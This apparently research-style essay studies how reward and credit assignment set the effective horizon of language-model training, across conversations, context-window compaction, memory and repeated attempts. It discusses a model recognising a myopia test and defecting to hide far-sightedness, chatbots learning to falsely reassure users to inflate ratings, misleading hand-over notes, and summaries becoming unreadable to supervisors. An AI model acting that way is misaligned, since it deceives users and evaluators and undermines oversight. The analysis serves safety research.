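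These experiments measured performance rather than myopia, and the setup probably doesn't contain the incentive that Krueger and colleagues studied. Xu and colleagues kept the validation tasks separate from the training tasks, so nothing a model does in a training task should make its next validation task easier. The outer loop assigns credit across episodes, but a model's actions in one episode don't seem to affect its results in later ones. That would change if a developer chose between deployed checkpoints (saved versions of a model) based on how their users behaved weeks later.

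Selection can also change language-model agents without any planning on their part. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), charging a population of agents for the tokens they used made their accuracy collapse, although nobody told them about the charge or gave them feedback. Low token use went together with low accuracy in the underlying model, so selecting for low token use also selected for low accuracy. An agent that uses fewer tokens saves money immediately, so this isn't a case of investing in the future.

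No one seems to have published a run of the game against one's past self on a language model. A post by one of the test's inventors, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, proposed trying it. A tester could describe the game and its goal in a prompt, but the post warns that the result might depend heavily on the wording. *Coopshift* (2026) gives this concern some support. In that study, models from seven lineages saw the same record of earlier rounds in various games. The prompt then told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99 per cent chance of another and that they should maximise long-run points. The second prompt raised or lowered cooperation, depending on the game and the version of the model. Because that prompt also changed the stated goal, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the game's expected length.

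The post's preferred test is to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. It treats continued cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and as a reason not to deploy it without further investigation. A commenter objects that the model might only be imitating a far-sighted character from its training data. The author suggests moving the test far from anything the model could imitate, perhaps by using an invented language. A capable model might also recognise the test, especially if it had read the original paper, and defect to hide its far-sightedness.

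A model may also keep cooperating simply because it rarely tries defecting. In the simplest policy, the average push towards defection is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of cooperating, so it is about 250 times weaker when the model cooperates 99.9 per cent of the time than when it cooperates half the time. Human writing often praises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so a language model might start out cooperating almost every time. A tester could reduce this problem by first training the model to choose each action about half the time.

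## Should a chatbot be rewarded per turn or per conversation?

In the game against one's past self, each step is a single decision with its own reward. In a conversation, a developer can treat each token, each reply or the whole conversation as one decision, and must also choose how much of the later conversation counts towards the reward for each decision. "Turn-level" and "conversation-level" can refer to either choice, but only the choice of how much later conversation to count determines how myopic the training is.

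Developers have usually rewarded chatbots per turn, so a reply gets no credit for what happens later in the conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and training makes highly scored replies more likely. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the simplest way to apply this method to a conversation is to treat everything before the last reply as fixed context and train the model only on that reply. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) criticizes such single-turn objectives as "myopic" because the resulting models don't learn to gather information before they answer.

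### Which rewards reach which tokens

Suppose a conversation has $K$ replies and reply $k$ earns reward $r_k$, which may be zero for every reply but the last. If the whole conversation is one decision, every token in it gets the same multiplier in the policy-gradient update:

$$A = (r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K) - b$$

If each reply is a decision, the tokens of reply $k$ share a multiplier of their own:

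$$A_k = (r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_{k+h}) - V_k$$

Here $V_k$ is the average result the model would achieve from that point, and $h$ is the length of the credit window in later turns. Researchers call a multiplier with this kind of baseline an *advantage*. The decision is a single reply whatever the value of $h$.

If each token is a decision, each token has its own multiplier. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places a reply's reward on its last token, and it counts as a later reward for the earlier tokens. The calculation can stop at that token, or it can skip the user's message and continue into the next reply.

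Training can give each token credit for the final outcome of an episode even when it computes advantages separately within each reply. Chen and colleagues describe a version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, that works this way. Before computing advantages, the software copies the reward for the whole episode onto the end of every reply.

### Noise against short sight

A score for a whole conversation is a noisy measure of any single reply. If each of ten replies adds an equal amount of independent random variation to the final score, a developer who uses that score to judge one reply needs about ten times as many conversations as one who can isolate the reply's own contribution. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit in language-model training, warns that no such multiplier holds in general, because the noise also depends on the baseline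 and on how the decisions are related. Even so, a single score for a long attempt doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. In one coding setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns, and such a score penalises one wrong tool call on the third turn no more than the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

Rewarding each turn separately is less noisy but misses benefits that appear only in later turns. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks a chatbot to summarise last year's sales. "Last year" is equally likely to mean the calendar year or the firm's financial year, and the chatbot can either guess or ask. A rater who sees only the first reply gives a guess 6 out of 10 and a question 4, because the guess looks complete. After a guess, the final summary scores 9 if the guess was right and 3 if it was wrong, which averages 6. After a question, the final summary scores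 9.

If the chatbot currently guesses half the time, the average multipliers are:

| Reward for the first reply | Guess | Ask | Multiplier for guessing | Multiplier for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 6 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| The final score | 6 | 9 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| The average of both scores | 6 | 6.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| An accurate forecast of the final score | 6 | 9 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

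The first scheme reinforces guessing and the others reinforce asking, though the third does so only weakly because the question's low initial rating still counts. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses this kind of reward, training an assistant to maximise its average rating across the turns of a conversation with a simulated user. Splitting the replies into tokens would change how credit is shared within a reply, but not whether guessing or asking is reinforced.

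The noise shows up in individual conversations. Under the second scheme, a lucky guess gets +1.5, the same as a question. An unlucky guess gets −4.5, and so does the reply that follows it, even if that reply is an excellent correction.

### One score for every reply

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to apply one score to every token in an attempt. The model attempts the same task several times. The software scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average, divides by the group's standard deviation and applies the result to the whole attempt (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*). If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, every token in the two successful attempts gets +1 and every token in the two failures gets −1.

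Giving one reward for the whole conversation is simple and doesn't require judging individual replies. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), many methods for multi-turn tasks still extend single-turn training in this way, though credit gets harder to assign as interactions lengthen. Most of the newer methods try to identify which replies mattered while still counting rewards over the whole conversation.

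### Comparing replies from the same point

Feng and colleagues add a second comparison to GRPO. They search the recorded attempts for identical situations, such as the same page of search results in an online shop. For each action taken there, they add up the rewards from that step to the end, discounting later ones, and compare the total with the average for all actions taken in that situation. In their example, one agent picks the wrong item, goes back, picks the right one and succeeds. Another clicks "next page" and fails. Picking the right item ranks first, picking the wrong item ranks second because the reward came more steps later, and clicking "next page" ranks last.

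The method scores each step separately, but each score still includes everything up to the end of the episode. It suits web pages better than conversations, because a conversation's history grows with every message and rarely repeats exactly. When an action is the only one in its group, its score equals the group average, so it gets no step-level credit. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) avoids these groups of one by weighting situations by how similar they are in meaning.

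Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, creates the comparison on purpose. The software picks a random turn, has the model write two replies to the same history, and continues both conversations to the end. The difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the replies. Training then adjusts the model's probabilities $\pi$ so that, for replies $y$ and $y'$ with final scores $R$ and $R'$,

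$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')} \approx \eta\,(R - R')$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. In the sales example, asking leads to a final score 3 points higher on average. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the odds of asking rather than guessing rise by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, which moves the probability of asking from 50 to about 57 per cent.

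Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on 500 test prompts. Averaged over the five turns, REFUEL won 56.6 per cent of comparisons, against 54.2 per cent for the best method that trained only the last reply. The two methods tied on the first turn, and REFUEL led by nearly five points on the third and fourth but by less than one on the fifth. A win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so these results are modest evidence for assigning credit across turns.

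A second experiment used questions that people had written in advance, so they didn't change in response to the chatbot. On one of its two datasets, a method that credited replies at any turn with the final score, but took its conversation histories from existing data, won 34 per cent of comparisons. Training only the last reply on the same histories won 70 per cent, and REFUEL, which generates its histories with the current model, won 80 per cent. On the other dataset, the first two methods were one percentage point apart. Crediting earlier replies with the final score can therefore work less well than training only the last reply when a model trains on conversations it wouldn't have had itself.

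### Learning to forecast the result

ArCHer, Zhou and colleagues' method, replaces repeated continuations with a *critic*, a second model that forecasts the total reward from a given point. After each turn, training moves the critic's forecast $Q$ for reply $a$ in situation $s$ towards

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted forecast for the next situation, $s'$. Information about the final result thus works its way back to earlier turns over many updates. The software then scores each reply by how far its forecast exceeds the average for that situation, and delivers this score at the end of the reply. In the sales example, the critic would learn that conversations with an answered question tend to end at 9, and the chatbot would then receive credit as soon as it asked.

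One test of ArCHer was Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify a hidden word from a set of 157 and loses a point for every turn until it succeeds. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Part of this gain comes from reusing old conversations, which PPO discards, so turn-level credit doesn't explain all of it.

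Chen and colleagues train a critic to make forecasts for both replies and tokens. The multiplier for token $j$ of reply $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}\right)$$

The bar denotes an average over the reply, so the bracketed term averages zero and only moves credit within the reply. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so.

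They compared several methods on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using a three-billion-parameter model and sparse rewards. GRPO solved 29 per cent of the puzzles, token-level PPO with credit across turns 35 per cent, Feng and colleagues' method 64 per cent, a turn-level version of PPO 78 per cent and the combined method 85 per cent. All five give earlier actions credit for later results, so the improvement doesn't come from making training more myopic. But the ranking depends on the task. With more frequent rewards, GRPO scored 61 per cent and Feng and colleagues' method 48 per cent. Sokoban is also very different from talking to a person, and the reported error margins leave out variation between training runs because they come from sampling each trained model repeatedly.

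### Simulating the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM brings the same idea to conversations between people and chatbots. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply as follows:

1. The model writes a candidate reply.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini in their experiments, plays the user and pursues a goal that the chatbot can't see.
3. The two continue the conversation for up to $w$ further turns.
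4. The software scores each resulting conversation for task success and for engagement, as judged by a language model, and subtracts a penalty for length.
5. The average over the sampled conversations becomes the reward for the original reply.

Wu and colleagues give a real counterpart to the sales example. A simulated user asked for a program to split a text file into words, without specifying the details. One reply guessed, converting the text to lower case and deleting common words, and the final program was wrong. Another reply asked about these choices first, which led to a correct program. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the guess. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, since neither had yet solved the problem. When the replies were scored over two or three simulated turns, the one that asked scored far higher.

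The trained model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, also did better across whole tasks. In mathematics, the best training variant raised accuracy from 11 to 16.5 per cent, while instructing the original model to ask questions raised it to 12.5 per cent. Training against a simulated user also benefited real users, at least when writing documents. In a study of 201 people who did this with an assistant, Wu and colleagues report 17.6 per cent higher satisfaction and 10.4 per cent less time spent.

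The model also learned to ask when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, the version trained on coding asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent for the original model. It answered unambiguous questions directly 72 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses the burden on users by varying how much interaction the assistant is allowed during training.

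### Patience and steering

When credit extends to the end of a conversation, a chatbot is rewarded for any early move that raises the final score. Asking a question raises the score by improving the work, but a chatbot could also raise it by lowering the user's expectations, discouraging them from checking the work, or talking them into an easier task.

Suppose the final score in the sales example is the user's own rating, and the chatbot has a third option. It guesses the year and assures the user, without evidence, that both kinds of year give almost the same figures. Most users then don't check, and the final rating averages 9.5 even though half the summaries cover the wrong year. A rater who looks only at the first reply gives it 5, because the claim is unsupported. These numbers are invented too:

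| Reward for the first reply | Guess | Ask | Guess and reassure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | **6** | 4 | 5 |
| The user's final rating | 6 | 9 | **9.5** |
| A check of the final summary against the year the user meant | 6 | **9** | 6 |

Conversation-level myopia wouldn't prevent this, because the false reassurance earns reward before the conversation ends. The third row suggests that it would be better to keep crediting each turn for later results, but measure those results by something the chatbot can't change by persuading the user.

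The experiments above weren't designed to detect steering, so we don't know how often it would emerge. CollabLLM's results give some evidence for it and some against. Part of the reward comes from comparing the finished work with a reference solution, which flattery can't affect, but another part is the engagement score. On document editing, one variant doubled that score from 46 to 92 out of 100, while similarity to the target document rose only from 32 to 37. This could mean that the model learned to please the judge more than to help. But people in the user study finished sooner, which is hard to explain if the model was mainly learning to keep them talking. The short window also limits the incentive to manipulate, since a manipulation that takes ten turns to work gets no reward when the simulation stops after two.

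Turn-level credit removes the pressure to steer the conversation only if a turn's score doesn't estimate what happens later. ArCHer scores each reply as soon as it ends, but the score comes from a critic that learned from earlier conversations to forecast results. If reassured users gave higher ratings in those conversations, the critic will predict better results for reassuring replies, and the chatbot will get credit for them immediately. Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode leaves out forecasts, so applying it here could make the training seem more myopic than it is.

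A useful test of a reward scheme is whether it would score a reply higher if the reply became better at manipulating users and nothing else about it changed. A critic trained on user ratings would, but an overseer of the kind MONA proposes need not, because it can mark down an unsupported claim however well the claim works on users. The overseer can also approve a good question immediately, which corrects the bias towards guessing instead of asking. The protection against manipulation weakens if the developer later adjusts the overseer's judgements to predict users' final ratings, because the overseer then becomes another critic trained on those ratings.

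Developers can also reward an agent directly for gathering information. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward at the clarifying question, based on how much information the question yields. The method isn't myopic, because it keeps a reward for the final answer, and neither reward measures how the user feels.

Rewarding each reply on its own also has a drawback, because a chatbot can please a user immediately by agreeing with them. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study complained that the original Llama model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything." If the developer can check the finished work, it is probably better to reward the whole conversation based on that work. When the only measure is the user's opinion, as in much advice and companionship, judging each reply carefully seems safer, even if the chatbot then asks fewer useful questions.

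## Where does a task end when it outlasts the context window?

The conversations that Wu and colleagues simulated fit easily inside one context window, but an agent's task often outgrows its window, and the agent then has to continue without most of what it has read and done. The coding agent that replaced the login system relied on compaction and saved notes. In a hand-over, the model writes down what a new instance needs to know, and the new instance starts from that text. The main instance can also give part of the job to a *subagent*, another instance that works in its own window and sends back a short report.

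*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how far notes could replace changes to a model's weights, argues that saved memories and compaction are functionally the same, since either way the model compresses information for a future instance. The essay also explains that this is hard because the model has to work out which of its knowledge comes from its current context and not from its weights, and guess how another instance will respond to the note. With both methods, the model writes text in one window that becomes useful only in a later one, so whether training improves that text depends on whether the writing is credited for results in the later window.

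### Four candidate boundaries

| Unit | What resets at its end | What training can reward there |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model's working memory, except for the summary; files and running programs stay as they are | Often nothing, because a window ends when the text gets too long, whether or not the agent has finished anything |
| Session | The conversation; files and saved notes stay | Whatever the agent has finished by then, such as code that passes its tests |
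| Task | In training, everything, if the software deletes the agent's files and notes after scoring; in real use, often nothing | The finished result |
| Project | Nothing, since people go on using and changing the product | Success with customers, which usually comes too late to train on |

When a rollout fits in one window, the first three units end together and the developer doesn't have to choose between them, but after compaction they no longer end together.

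### How one reward reaches several windows

The training software can store a rollout that fits in one window as a single piece of text. After a compaction, it stores two pieces, the first ending with the summary and the second beginning with it. The summary is the model's output in the first piece and part of its input in the second. Training adjusts the model only for the tokens it writes, so the summary's credit depends on the multiplier applied to the first piece. If that multiplier reflects only what the agent achieved in the first window, the summary gets no credit for helping in the second. Basing the multiplier on the result of the whole task gives the summary that credit and makes both windows part of one episode.

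Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, use the result of the whole task. Their model answers questions about documents that are too long for its window. It reads 5,000 tokens at a time, and after each part it replaces its memory, a text of at most 1,024 tokens, with a new version. It sees nothing else of the earlier parts. At the end it answers from the memory alone and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in GRPO, the software compares the attempt's reward $R_i$ with its group's average $\bar{R}$. Every token in window $j$ of attempt $i$ gets the multiplier

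$$A_{i,j} = R_i - \bar{R}$$

The window number $j$ doesn't appear on the right, so the first memory update gets exactly the same credit as the final answer.

Yu and colleagues trained on documents of about 60,000 tokens, which the model read in twelve parts before answering in a final window, so credit crossed twelve window boundaries. Their larger, 14-billion-parameter model answered 80 per cent of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71 per cent on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which it read in 700 parts. A comparison model with a million-token window scored zero on documents of 896,000 tokens. The result shows that a habit of writing for later windows can extend well beyond the number of windows rewarded in training. The model may not be planning 700 windows ahead, however, because every update calls for the same skill.

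### Which summary deserves the credit?

Giving every window the same credit is crude. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two failures. In one, a search tool returns false information, the memory records it accurately and the answer is wrong. In the other, the tool returns the right fact but the memory leaves it out. Both memories get the same negative multiplier, though only the second is faulty.

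*MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shared multiplier and adds another for the tokens of each summary, based on how probable the model finds the correct answer when it sees that summary. An earlier method, MEM1, combined memory with reasoning but, as Li and colleagues point out, had no separate objective for memory. On tasks that combine several questions, they report an F1 score 7.1 points above the best earlier method, with 73 per cent fewer tokens. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the output is right with how much of the right answer the output contains.

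Yan and colleagues compare the correct answer's probability under the new memory with its probability under the old one, so a summary gets no credit for facts already in the old memory. When a tool has returned false information, that information is in view under both memories, so the difference is close to zero and this comparison barely penalizes a summary that records it faithfully. On a test that involves searching Wikipedia, this method scored 2.6 F1 points higher than MemPO.

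Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead prompt the model after each summary to state its progress and what it still needs. They reward summaries that make the model less uncertain about its answer. On documents of 3.5 million tokens, this raised the accuracy of the larger MemAgent model from 71 to 76 per cent. However, an incorrect summary can also reduce uncertainty. The coding agent's note that the payment tests fail at random would leave its successor less uncertain than an accurate note that the cause is unknown. The reward for the final result corrects this only if the final check includes those tests.

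All these methods keep the final reward on every summary. They divide the credit more finely but don't shorten the episode.

### A matrix of memories and targets

In *Learning What to Remember*, Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) measure what each rewrite of a memory adds, both immediately and later. Their method, Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO), uses two models. A *writer* goes through a document in parts and replaces the memory after each part. A *reader*, which stays fixed during training, uses a memory and one part of the document to extract information, such as which methods a scientific paper tests on which datasets.

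Let $F_{t,j}$ be the reader's score on part $j$ when it has the memory as it stood after rewrite $t$. In real use, the reader always has the latest memory, so only the scores $F_{j,j}$ count. During training, the software also tries earlier memories on later parts. Suppose a paper has three parts and names its dataset only in the first. The first rewrite saves the name, and the second replaces it with a detail that helps only with part 2. With invented scores, the matrix might look like this:

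| Memory given to the reader | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After rewrite 1 | **4** | 5 | 6 |
| After rewrite 2 | | **6** | 3 |
| After rewrite 3 | | | **4** |

The bold scores are those that count in real use. The gain of rewrite $t$ is the sum of the differences it makes to the current part and all $N-t$ later ones:

$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} \left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right)$$

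The first rewrite doesn't help with part 1, where the reader can see the dataset's name anyway, but it adds 3 on part 2 and 4 on part 3, so its gain is 7. The second adds 1 now but loses 3 later, for a gain of −2. The third has a gain of 1. Later rewrites start from the text of earlier ones, so each rewrite's return $G_t$ is its own gain plus all later gains. The returns are 6, −1 and 1. The software then subtracts a running average for that position in the document and rescales the result to get the multiplier.

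### Why the average update stays the same

Subtracting the old memory's scores might seem to change what the writer learns to do. Tang and colleagues prove that it doesn't, at least on average. For any later part $j$, the gains of rewrites $t$ to $j$ add up to

$$(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}) + (F_{t+1,j} - F_{t,j}) + \dots + (F_{j,j} - F_{j-1,j}) = F_{j,j} - F_{t-1,j}$$

because everything in between cancels. Adding up all the parts from $t$ onwards gives

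$$G_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} F_{j,j} - \Phi_t, \qquad \Phi_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} F_{t-1,j}$$

The first sum is the total score in real use from this point on. The second, $\Phi_t$, is what the old memory would have scored if the writer had never changed it again. The old memory exists before the writer chooses a new one, so $\Phi_t$ is the same for every possible rewrite $m$. Its average contribution to the update is

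$$\sum_m \pi_\theta(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m)\,\Phi_t = \Phi_t \sum_m \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(m) = \Phi_t \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

since the probabilities of all possible rewrites always add up to 1. $\Phi_t$ therefore does the same job as the baseline in an ordinary policy gradient, reducing noise without changing the average direction. Tang and colleagues checked this with an untrained writer and found that subtracting $\Phi_t$ lowered the variance of the gradient by about 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 43. The proof applies to the objective and not to each actual update, which the software also clips and rescales.

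MGPO therefore has the same horizon as a method that adds up the reader's scores to the end of the document. Under both methods, the incentivized episode is the whole document.

### Four ways to give credit

Tang and colleagues compared this scheme, which they call FULL, with three others. TERMINAL uses a single score for the whole document. FACTUAL adds up the reader's actual scores from the current part to the end. MYOPIC gives each rewrite only the difference it makes to the current part, and then adds the same kind of difference for every later rewrite. In the example, the returns are:

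| Scheme | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTUAL | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| MYOPIC | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| FULL | 6 | −1 | 1 |

MYOPIC's name is confusing because its returns also run to the end of the document, but it has much the same effect as a boundary at each window. Suppose the second and third rewrites had left the memory unchanged, so that the dataset's name still led to scores of 5 and 6. FULL would give the first rewrite 7, while MYOPIC would give it 0, since the old and new memories would be identical on each later part. Under MYOPIC, a rewrite gets no credit for information that stays useful. The proof doesn't cover MYOPIC either, because the scores MYOPIC subtracts on later parts depend on the rewrite being evaluated.

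The experiment used scientific papers averaging about 7,000 tokens, which the writer read in parts of 1,024 tokens. Without a memory, the reader scored 40.0 on grouping mentions of the same thing and 18.0 on finding relations. With a writer trained under FULL, it scored 51.3 and 26.5. Training also cut the average memory from 202 tokens to 43. FULL was the only scheme that consistently beat having no memory on both measures. One test paper introduces the method OHEM and the dataset PASCAL VOC 2007 in its first part. Three parts later, it mentions OHEM and the software framework Caffe, but not the dataset. The reader with the memory linked OHEM to the dataset, while the reader without it proposed two wrong links to Caffe.

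FULL also kept some rewrites that lowered the score on the current part but raised it on later ones. The writer had learned to give up reward now for reward in a later window. The developers wanted this behaviour, although it counted as a failure in Krueger and colleagues' game against one's past self.

The comparison is weaker evidence about horizons than the scheme's name suggests. FACTUAL has the same objective as FULL and an equally long horizon, yet it didn't consistently beat having no memory, so credit that reaches the end of the document is not enough if it is too noisy. TERMINAL's failure doesn't rule out a single final reward either. When Tang and colleagues retrained MemAgent on these papers with one reward per attempt and eight attempts per document, it scored 50.9 and 24.9 with the same reader, close to FULL. The reported error margins come from testing each trained writer four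 times, so they don't include differences between training runs. The trained writer beat an untrained one by only 0.8 and 1.6 points on website privacy policies, which it hadn't trained on.

The method was tested on information extraction and would be harder to apply to autonomous work. The later parts of a document are the same whatever the writer saves, so the software can try old memories on them with little computation. A coding agent's summary, however, affects which files it edits next. To fill in the matrix, a developer would have to rerun the job from each summary and have a reliable score for every stage.

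### Reward summed over several attempts

Credit can also cross a boundary where the world resets completely. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let a model try the same task up to three times, always from the same starting point. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next, and the next attempt begins with the reflections and the records of earlier attempts in view. Their method, LaMer, gives an action in attempt $n$ the return

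$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \gamma\, g^{(n+1)} + \gamma^2 g^{(n+2)} + \dots$$

where $g^{(n)}$ is the reward from that action to the end of its own attempt, and the later terms are the total rewards of later attempts. The reflection earns credit from the attempt that follows it. The discount $\gamma$ is usually 0.6.

A hypothetical example with two attempts shows the effect of the later terms. An agent can make its best guess, which succeeds half the time, but if it fails the agent learns nothing. Or it can explore, which succeeds 40 per cent of the time but raises the chance of success on the second attempt to 90 per cent. With $\gamma$ at zero, the expected return is 0.5 for guessing and 0.4 for exploring. With $\gamma$ at 0.6, it is $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ for guessing and $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \approx 0.72$ for exploring, so training favours exploring.

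Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with Feng and colleagues' method, which rewards each attempt separately. Both used the same four-billion-parameter model and the same number of attempts per update. The numbers are success rates in per cent:

| Task | Trained on | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | single attempts | 41.6 | 44.1 |
| | summed attempts | 42.4 | 55.9 |
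| Minesweeper | single attempts | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| | summed attempts | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | single attempts | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| | summed attempts | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and shopping, the model trained on reward summed across attempts did worse at first and much better later. Jiang and colleagues call each attempt an episode, since it ends with a score and a fresh start. In Carlsmith's terms, each attempt is an intuitive episode, while the incentivized episode is the whole series. Resetting the environment therefore doesn't produce myopia if the developer lets the model see text from earlier attempts and training credits earlier actions for later results.

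The model did slightly better on all three tasks when it saw only its reflections on earlier attempts, not the full records. With so little carried over, a person could read or delete all of it. The credit is also easy to adjust, since setting $\gamma$ to zero restores separate episodes. The best value depended on the task, about 0.6 for Sokoban and shopping and 0.9 for Minesweeper.

### Training across compaction in practice

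Cursor, which makes a code editor, already trains its coding model, Composer, on tasks that outlast the context window. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* (March 2026) that Composer summarises its own context during reinforcement learning, which gives them a training signal from rollouts much longer than the window. An episode in this training must therefore span several windows. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, Composer's summaries halved the errors caused by compacting the context, compared with an elaborate prompt, and used a fifth of the tokens. In one case, the model worked for 170 turns on a single problem and several times reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000.

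*CompactionRL* (2026) reports a similar method for the open GLM models. The method raised GLM-4.5-Air's first-try success rate by 7.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and by 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The developers then used it to train the much larger GLM-5.2.

Such training rewards a summary for helping the agent in the next window, regardless of whether people can understand it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that rewarding notes for their later usefulness might make them very dense and hard to read. Those thousand or so tokens are all a supervisor has to show what an agent carried through a compaction, so their readability matters for safety as well as convenience.

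### The task as the episode

The most defensible episode for such an agent is the task, from when it receives the assignment until the developer scores the result. There is no finished result to judge before then, and in training the software can delete the files and notes at the same point. The score must also exclude the results of later tasks. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches an untested proposal to score a model's notes partly by how well new instances do on other tasks, which would make training reward memory that outlives the task.

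Setting the boundary at the end of the window would remove the reward for good summaries. If the coding agent has room on Monday for either one more repair or a careful summary, a score for that window alone favours the repair. How much this short-sightedness harms results depends on how much the work changes. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied problems small enough to solve exactly in *Learning What to Remember*, which shares its main title with Tang and colleagues' paper but is a different work. An agent could keep three of six items over nine steps, and recovering a dropped item was slow and carried a penalty. When the same items stayed useful throughout, a planner that considered only the current step made perfect choices. When the useful items changed over time, its results fell 31.5 per cent short of the best possible, and looking two steps ahead cut the shortfall to 14.6 per cent.

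Ending the episode at the context window also weakens training against misleading summaries. If the final check includes the payment tests, scoring the whole task penalizes Monday's note that those tests fail at random, while scoring Monday's window alone does not. But if the final check omits those tests, scoring the whole task reinforces the note, because ignoring the tests helped the agent finish.

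The drawback of treating the whole task as the episode is that longer tasks make the incentivized episode longer. Training on five-day jobs rewards effects up to five days away, and the end of a context window doesn't stop the agent from working toward them, because its files and notes survive. Developers who want short horizons can limit the length of training tasks or split a long job into stages and score each separately. An overseer of the kind MONA proposes could judge each hand-over summary as soon as the model writes it, so that a useful summary earns reward even though credit stops at the end of the stage.

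Kang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think this could work. A simple scoring rule, trained on separate problems to predict which items would be useful, came within 10.1 per cent of the best possible result without looking ahead. But its training relied on records of which items were needed to answer later questions. An overseer without such records may approve a summary that omits a crucial detail, and the mistake will become apparent only in a later stage, after the summary has been rewarded.

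## Which deployed assistants remember or keep learning?

A developer can delete an agent's notes at the end of a training task, but a deployed assistant keeps its notes. By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all carry information from one chat to the next, and coding agents kept notes on each project. Most of this memory is text that the model rereads later. Few companies report that using a product changes the model's weights.

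A system is a *continual learner* if its use after deployment causes lasting changes in it. These can be changes to the model's weights, to stored text, or to the software and tools around the model. Even one saved sentence meets this definition, so continual learners vary widely in how well they learn. A strong one updates constantly and picks up useful knowledge and skills from little experience, without losing abilities it already had.

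### How one chat reaches the next

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she is moving from Leeds to Glasgow in June. In July, she asks it to find her a dentist. The assistant could take the move into account in several ways.

The simplest form of memory is a list of *saved facts*. The model adds an entry during a chat because the user asks it to or because the detail seems useful. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of such a list with a small group of users that February, and the feature launched in April. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how the system has changed since, the model relied on strong cues such as the word "remember", and entries went out of date. For example, an entry about a user's upcoming move might stay on the list unchanged after the user had moved.

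With *retrieval*, the software searches old chats and copies relevant passages into the new context window, so nobody has to write anything in advance. Anthropic gave Claude this ability before any other memory of past chats. According to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, Claude searched only when the user told it to and built no profile of the user. Claude would suggest a Glasgow dentist to the user in the example only if she mentioned the earlier chat.

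A *generated profile* is a description of the user that a model writes from many chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes one in an older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have. The software updates a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, and each new chat outside a project starts with it.

Users can also write the text themselves. Claude Code reads a *project instruction file*, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. Anthropic recommends using it for anything the user would otherwise have to explain again, such as how to run the tests. Claude can draft the file or add to it on request. The model treats the file as context, so it doesn't always follow the instructions in it. ChatGPT's custom instructions serve a similar purpose for chats, and the user could put her new address there.

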